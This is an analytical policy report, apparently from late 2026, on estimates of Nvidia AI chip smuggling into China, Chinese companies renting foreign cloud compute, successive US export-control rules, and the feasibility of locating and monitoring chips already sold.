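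Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the $510 million that prosecutors trace to China comes to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are mostly Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents. But they may be in warehouses that nobody checked rather than in China.

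*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's later reporting, which shows that Nvidia's explanation has changed. In November 2025 Nvidia said that its checks had found everything in place. A month later it said that it had visited further warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found there. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed by 50,000. If Nvidia checked the sites against that count, it could have found nothing missing even if some chips were gone.

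Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips that November. This suggests that a manufacturer's refusal to sell may not stop a determined buyer from getting its chips, though the records don't show that any of these chips went on to China.

The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 17 November that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department began in 2024. Its statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and was not on the Entity List, a US blacklist. Its absence from the list has caused a dispute inside the US government, and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the treasury secretary had asked the commerce secretary to explain it.

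Nvidia no longer seems to deny that chips are smuggled into China, judging by its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Members of Congress interviewed him for 11 hours on 1 December 2026, and a senior Democrat who took part said Huang now agreed that some chips had reached China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Huang still said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

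US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, but a charge doesn't always mean that chips reached China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, after a second set of charges in March 2026, Nvidia said the accused had failed its customer checks and received no GPUs from it. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed.

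### Do other estimates confirm the total?

Three groups have published estimates for 2024 or 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

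The estimates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up China's chips from every source and projects smuggling in 2025 from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. All three rely on much the same press investigations from 2024. If the reporters happened to meet unusually large dealers, or dealers who exaggerated their sales, all three estimates would be too high.

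Epoch AI adds new evidence for 2025, mainly the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed reports. Its estimate differs from the others mostly in which chips it assumes were smuggled. Its total of 466,000 chips is only about a quarter higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure of 378,000, but it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as an H100.

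In a rough check of its own, CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same ones.

### Why 3 per cent of the world's compute matters

Smuggled chips are more troublesome than their number suggests because there are no reliable records of them. When a cloud company buys chips lawfully, the seller knows the buyer and can usually find out where the chips are. The paperwork for a smuggled chip may still name a company in another country as its owner. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) warned that BIS had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be.

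A government that later tried to locate the chips already sold would start from those records, as would inspectors checking an international limit on AI. The two ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than it thinks Chinese companies own lawfully. If China declared only its lawful chips, the inspectors would have little idea how many others to look for.

The quantities are also large if the goal is to keep a fixed capability out of China's reach. The median of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 23 times the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. In 2023 CNAS suggested that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI laboratory needs, but its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

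However, smuggled chips are worth less to their buyers than chips bought openly. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. One order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each, compared with a launch price of about $34,000. Buyers also can't get official repairs, though workshops in Shenzhen can do some repairs.

Many of the deals are small. In 2024, reporters found sellers who handled dozens of chips a month, and one seller said that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A developer who buys this way may end up with a cluster of mixed chips, which hampers training a frontier model much more than running a finished one.

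The handicap is also smaller for rich buyers. If the allegations are right, most of the known smuggled computing power moved in very large deals, whose buyers could have built proper clusters. Supply also seems to have been good. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quotes a distributor who said the trade was "like a seafood market" and that there was no shortage.

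### Does smuggling grow with the world's stock or follow the rules?

A 2023 CNAS paper, summarising IAPS's longer study *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, estimated that smugglers would bring only hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China that year. It predicted that smuggling would grow because AI would become a higher priority for the Chinese state, more controlled chips around the world would mean more chances to divert some, and chips sold elsewhere would keep improving while the US limit on sales to China stayed fixed.

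Smuggling grew enormously. CNAS's simulations of a concerted smuggling effort had an upper bound of about 4 per cent of the world's AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 per cent of the computing power sold worldwide. The percentages aren't quite comparable, since CNAS counted chips and Epoch AI counts computing power, but Epoch AI's central estimate seems to be close to CNAS's extreme case.

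By Epoch AI's figures, smuggled computing power and the world's stock both tripled from 2024 to 2025, which fits the idea that smuggling follows that stock. But the number of smuggled chips rose only 1.7-fold, so much of the growth in smuggled computing power came from faster chips.

The timing of the first surge in smuggling fits changes in the export rules better than it fits growth in the world's stock of chips. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the banned chips, so they had little reason to buy from smugglers. Allen, a policy analyst, told a congressional committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before that month. By early 2024, after BIS had banned those chips too, Allen's industry sources were describing large H100 smuggling operations. The world's stock grew quickly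 during those months, but not nearly fast enough to explain an increase from a few thousand smuggled chips to more than 100,000 a year.

A second rule change gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally over about three months in 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted that block in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is not publicly known whether smuggling recovered.

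Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't settle the question, because Epoch assumed the quarterly pattern when it divided the 2024 total according to H100 production and the 2025 total according to the dates of the H20 ban. The rules also change in response to smuggling, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported that the US announced tougher chip controls after the Megaspeed allegations became prominent.

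The most plausible explanation is that the rules determine whether smuggling is profitable, and the number of chips sold worldwide determines how many smugglers can get. Enforcement may also matter. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow. If Beijing let Chinese companies buy the H200s that Washington has approved, they would have much less reason to smuggle H100s, but they would still have a reason to smuggle Blackwells, which are too fast to qualify for the same review.

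## What power does the exporting country keep over chips in other countries' data centres?

A Chinese company can use a Blackwell chip without smuggling it into China. Until November 2026, US rules did not stop it from renting one in Malaysia or Japan over the internet.

The US government has a lot of legal power over chips in foreign data centres but much less practical power. It can decide whether a data centre gets its next shipment. But it can't inspect the building unless the host government agrees, and it has no way to switch off the chips inside.

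### How US law follows a chip abroad

The foreign direct product rule makes a server subject to US export controls even if it ships from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

Those controls also cover later re-exports and in-country transfers. US regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country, so an owner may need a licence to start using a chip for something that BIS restricts, even if the chip doesn't move.

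Many of these requirements depend on what the seller or owner knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid liability by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a careful seller whose customer lies convincingly may have broken no rule, even though the chips went to someone the rules were meant to exclude.

### Who owns the chip, where is it, and who uses it?

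The answers can involve three different countries, and for years US rules depended on only two of them, the country where the chip's owner was headquartered and the country where the chip was located. The table shows whether supplying a new advanced chip needs a US licence in some typical cases. It assumes the Chinese AI company rents a large amount of compute.

| Owner | Location | Remote user | Licence before 19 November 2026? | Licence since then? |
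|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance subsidiary | Malaysia | ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company | Malaysia | Chinese AI company | No | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company | Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | Yes |
| US cloud company | Malaysia | Chinese AI company | No | Yes |
| US cloud company | Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | No, but the exporter has to report it |
| Japanese cloud company | Japan | Chinese AI company | No | Yes |
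| US cloud company | Ohio | Chinese AI company | No | No |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the old gap to a legal opinion from January 2009, in which BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. BIS repeated that view in 2014. It saw no export because only data crosses a border when a customer logs in.

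### How much compute did Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has published a total for Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, but Tan (2026) describes several cases in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but Tan gives no numbers for them.

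If INF Tech's chips are as fast as B200s, these two deals equal about 39,000 H100s, or 6 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. The total rented by Chinese companies must be higher, since it includes rentals by Alibaba and ByteDance. Countries other than the US and China received only 18 per cent of the compute added since 2022, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. That is an upper limit for rentals outside the United States, since Chinese companies can have rented only part of it. The range is too wide to show whether renting was a bigger problem than smuggling.

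Some analysts doubt that individual renters have enough chips to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train one. That holds for Grok 4, which they would need nearly eight years to train at 40 per cent utilisation, but they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in under three weeks. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 86 days.

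Rented chips also have advantages over smuggled ones. They come in clusters with fast links, the manufacturer will repair them, and the customer doesn't pay a smuggler's premium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

### Limits by country and by company

The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), usually called the diffusion rule, limited most countries to 790 million TPP of chips for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The United States and 18 close allies had no limit, and countries under a US arms embargo received no allocation.

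Large cloud companies could avoid the country limits. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a company with its headquarters in the US or one of its close allies could apply for "universal" approval, which let it build data centres anywhere except embargoed countries without a new licence each time. The company had to pass strict vetting and meet security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a Q&A that chips sent to these companies would not count towards the host country's allocation.

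In return, an approved company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the US and the close allies, according to the conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country, and American companies had to keep at least half in the US. So a US company with 1 million H100-equivalents could have put up to 250,000 in places such as Malaysia, India and the Gulf, with at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

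These limits would have kept most compute within reach of the US and its allies, whoever the customers were. They were less useful for the goal of denying a fixed level of capability, since a single cluster of 50,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, called the rule poorly calibrated and complained that the government had drafted it without formally consulting the industry. It also rejected BIS's claim that the vast majority of AI technology would be unaffected. The European Commission objected that the rule limited some EU members but not others. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply.

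### Conditions attached to single deals

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with buyers one at a time, most visibly in the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance equals roughly 80,000 H100s, more than the diffusion rule would have allocated to a country over three years.

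When the US government licenses only some of the chips a buyer wants, it can influence the buyer's behaviour, because the next licence depends on that behaviour. This kind of leverage had already worked on G42, which said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American suppliers.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it also began requiring applicants to list every remote user based in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other countries, or owned by a company based in one of them. The buyer also had to screen its customers. For most of that year, sellers did not have to name the buyer's remote users when they sold Blackwells to Malaysia, even though those chips are much faster than H200s.

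### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The diffusion rule moved the provision for the fastest chips into a different part of the regulations. When the administration scrapped the diffusion rule and BIS stopped enforcing it, some companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

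The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that a licence was still necessary for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself was located.

Under the same guidance, "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips already installed "until further notice". BIS thus kept its claim to authority over those chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, the provision covers data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator.

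### What the November 2026 rule changed

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS published it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted what chips are used for, so it did not need to declare that renting access to them is an export. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. The summary line of Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips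 abroad*, wrongly places the data centres in the embargoed countries. BIS decides on applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia total roughly seven times that amount, and Tencent's in Japan total 45 times.

A threshold of 760 H100s keeps a Chinese renter far from the frontier, because a training run of 10^26 operations would take over ten years on that many chips. But it is much too high to stop the renter from reaching a fixed level of capability. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months, and they have enough memory to run more than 50 copies of the largest open models.

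BIS also tried to stop customers from splitting their work between sites. It adds up the compute in "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so a cloud company can't avoid the threshold by dividing a big customer between its own connected buildings. The definition may not cover a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of 40 unrelated companies and trains one model across them. Methods such as DiLoCo make that technically possible, though less efficient, and each operator would see only a small part of the job.

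Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and products people see on social media and in online shops, are exempt. The exemption matters a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems. However, a GPU that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an outsider would have trouble telling which it was doing.

### Five countries and an American exception

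The second part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Amazon can therefore bring chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so Amazon's supplier still needs a licence if Amazon wants to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

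The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep chips under American control, since US courts and regulators have direct authority over Amazon. A Malaysian cloud company may see it more as help for a competitor.

### Chips already delivered

The hardest question for BIS was how to treat Chinese customers who were already renting chips. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. If BIS had exempted those contracts, these customers could have kept using the chips into the 2030s.

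Instead it gave the operators 90 days. Those already providing significant compute to these companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". If a data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use counts as a transfer and needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

To penalise existing services, BIS threatens the operator's next shipment rather than the chips it already has. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. An operator that rented chips to Tencent in 2025 could reasonably point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which BIS had not withdrawn. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres.

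### What can the US do if an operator refuses?

The exporting country's strongest threat is to stop future supply, but its force depends on the operator's plans. A cloud company that expects to double its capacity every year would be commercially ruined within a few years without new Nvidia chips. A company that has already installed everything it needs for one seven-year contract has much less to lose, especially if it is a shell company that its owners plan to close when the contract ends. Buyers can also get around a refusal, as Megaspeed apparently did when it imported thousands of chips after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

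Refusing to repair chips reduces a data centre's computing power only slowly. If 9 per cent of chips failed each year, the rate that Shilov calculated for Meta's H100s, and nobody repaired or replaced any of them, an operator would still have 62 per cent of its chips working after five years. Independent repairers would fix some of the rest. Withholding software updates is an even weaker threat.

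Sanctions can hurt a company that depends on American banks, suppliers or customers. BIS can put an operator on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most US technology. It has also threatened host countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include import restrictions and a worse status in the US export system. The threat is serious because Malaysia and Thailand sell far more to the United States than they earn from renting chips. It is also clumsy, because Washington would have to start a trade dispute with a friendly country over the behaviour of a few data centres.

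American ownership gives the US government its fastest control over chips already installed abroad. A US cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, and the government can punish the company at home if it refuses to do so. Tan puts US hyperscalers' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. The host government could still seize the building in a crisis, although it would then have to run the chips without the owner's help.

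These measures are of little use if BIS doesn't know who the customers are. The rule makes data centres and exporters responsible for identifying each customer and its indirect owners. Tan lists ways around such checks, including anonymous shell companies and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they are technically able to.

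BIS can do little of this checking itself. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies, that controls on physical hardware had already strained BIS's resources. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security reported that one BIS officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The new rule then added the customers of every large foreign data centre to the agency's work.

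### What host governments want

Host countries want the investment but don't want the US government deciding which customers their companies may serve. Tan expects Southeast Asian governments to object most, because they would lose revenue and damage their relations with China while the US extended its authority over data centres on their territory.

Host governments have cooperated on smuggling. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. Singapore has prosecuted people accused of lying to server suppliers about where equipment was going, though it maintains that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Asking these governments to restrict rentals is harder, since a Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese customer breaks no Malaysian law and brings in foreign income.

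### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Critics of cloud controls expect foreign data centres to buy from Huawei to avoid the paperwork. Tan argues that the cost of checking customers would push operators towards Chinese hardware, and that their countries might then adopt Chinese technical standards. Nvidia argues that broad access to American compute keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

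The main weakness in the critics' argument, for now, is that Huawei has few chips to sell. Chinese companies were buying hundreds of thousands of gaming cards in 2026 because domestic production fell short, and Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. US policy also discourages switching to Huawei. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules and lead to fines or imprisonment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). A Malaysian operator that bought Ascends to escape American rules might therefore risk its supply of Nvidia chips.

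The objection will get stronger if Chinese production grows. Tan also describes an argument for holding cloud controls in reserve because the US can use them only once and should wait until Chinese AI is more threatening. Case-by-case licensing partly addresses this, since BIS can grant or refuse access as relations change, but it doesn't address the risk of retaliation. When the US extended its controls to Chinese majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

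### The gap inside the United States

Supporters of tighter rules think BIS still lacks a tool it needs. A sale to an American company for use in the United States isn't an export, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in a data centre in Ohio. Tan warned in May 2026 that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese customers to move to American ones.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly, wherever the chips are. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

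One argument for leaving this gap open is that it may help the US gather intelligence. US agencies can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so Chinese developers who rent from those providers may reveal what they are building. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred data centres in other countries for this reason. If the November rule pushes some of them into American data centres, they will keep their compute, but the US government will be able to see more of what they do and cut them off faster.

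An international limit on AI that stopped the production or sale of AI chips would remove one of these powers, the threat to withhold future shipments. That threat works because operators expect to buy faster chips later. Under such a limit, a data centre in Johor would have no future supply to lose, and the US government would need the Malaysian government's help to control the chips already there.

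## Can chips already sold be located and monitored?

A government can't control chips in someone else's building unless it knows they are there. Software can show roughly where a recent AI chip is if the chip's owner installs the software. Learning what the chip is computing is much harder, and will probably require inspectors, extra devices or new kinds of chip if the owner doesn't cooperate.

### What software can add and what needs new hardware

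Nvidia's H100 already has most of what a location check needs. Nvidia fuses secret keys onto each chip during manufacture, which let a remote computer verify the chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think manufacturers could add location checks by updating the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100.

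Chips without usable keys must be identified another way. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that recognises a chip by a fingerprint of its physical characteristics. This method gives a weaker guarantee than keys do, and it works only if somebody recorded the fingerprint before the chip went missing.

Software can also measure how much a chip computes, but an owner can interfere with the result. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its arithmetic operations, and Ansari says adapting them is the cheapest way to meter a training run. This method is also the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and an owner can reach them through the firmware.

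A meter that the owner can't alter, or a switch that stops the chip when its licence expires, needs new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an intermediate option, a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Installers would still have to find each chip.

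### How a location check works

1. A "landmark" server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, producing a code that nobody can produce without that key, and returns it.
3. The server confirms that the code came from the right key and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

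*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southern island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is almost certainly outside China. If the response takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Malaysia or Shanghai.

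A chip's reply to a server can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can delay it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how combining the delays from several servers narrows the chip's location to a region.

The accuracy depends on how close the servers are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located a B200 to within 79 kilometres with many servers nearby, and an older V100 to within 298 kilometres where the nearest server was farther away. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers this kind of check precise enough for export controls and harder to fake than GPS.

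Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner with unusually fast private cables could make a chip seem closer than it is. This would fool a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses a limit based on the speed of light. That limit is looser, so the regulator needs more servers near the chips.

The method depends on each chip's key staying secret. If an owner extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer in the chip's place. Anyone who takes over a landmark server can also falsify the results. These weaknesses probably explain why estimates of readiness differ. Avellar and Grunewald, who have smugglers in mind, think a government could introduce the checks in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years because it assumes that a well-resourced state will try to cheat.

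Location checks also can't find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected to a network. They don't show who is using a chip either, so a data centre in Johor that rents all its chips to a Chinese company would pass every check.

The cost of location verification is small for the industry. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most the launch price of about 370 H100s. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET favours location checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the debate has paid too little attention to their weaknesses.

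### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced software that tracks the location of its data-centre GPUs. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that the software had no "kill switch" to disable a chip remotely. In May 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service also monitors the chips' condition, which gives an honest owner a reason to install it.

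On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS. The timing was hardly accidental. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions from Congress on how its chips had reached China. (The board had reinstated Huang a week earlier.)

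The requirement should help with companies like Megaspeed, where Nvidia's count of chips has been disputed. It doesn't cover companies that buy chips for their own use, and a buyer of smuggled chips won't enrol them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results of the checks, so CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require controlled chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026.

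That version gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists data-centre inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, points out that any one of these would be enough. The bill also calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for them.

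The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Under that wording, an old chip would need a security mechanism if its owner resold it abroad, but probably not if the same owner kept it in the same place.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to it. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill on 18 November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

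The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups had earlier asked for a full technical review before any law was passed, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will lose trust in its chips if they think the US government can monitor them.

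Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course do it, though they never put that in writing. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips. It is fairer to call the checks untested than infeasible. Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use such a tool, but nobody has shown that the checks work at scale against an owner trying to defeat them.

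At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott complained about remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as well as smuggling, but location checks would help only with smuggling.

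### How soon would a new feature cover the stock?

If every new chip had a tracking feature from today and the world's stock of computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the feature would cover about 70 per cent of that stock after one year and 91 per cent after two. If the stock grew 1.3-fold a year, the feature would cover only 23 per cent after one year and 41 per cent after two.

Older chips would remain untracked, however fast the total grew. Suppose the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents when the tracking feature arrives. After two years of fast growth, the total would be about 545 million, and the original 50 million would still be untracked unless their owners had updated or retired them. Introducing the feature a year later would leave 165 million untracked.

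A feature that needs new hardware will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop meters and similar mechanisms, and another four years for enough chips to have them. The Chip Security Act would also not cover chips that stay in the United States, where 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is located.

The remaining untracked chips may matter most because anyone who wants to break the rules will look for chips without the feature. Smugglers had probably brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. These would be only about 0.1 per cent of a stock of 545 million, but they could still handle several large training runs at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against monitoring only new chips for the same reason,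 since the danger it addresses depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share.

### Records, inspections and signs of power use

The older methods of locating chips don't require a tracking feature in the chip. Investigators can start with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, then follow shipping papers and warehouse logs to the final building. This works best early in the supply chain. A few large distributors handle much of the trade, but they sell on to many small resellers around the world, and anyone can forge an invoice. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low.

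A central registry of chip serial numbers and owners would make almost every other method more useful, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be in a building. BIS's current records mostly show what companies have shipped, rather than what each site holds now. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one special approval programme, and could extend those requirements to other data centres.

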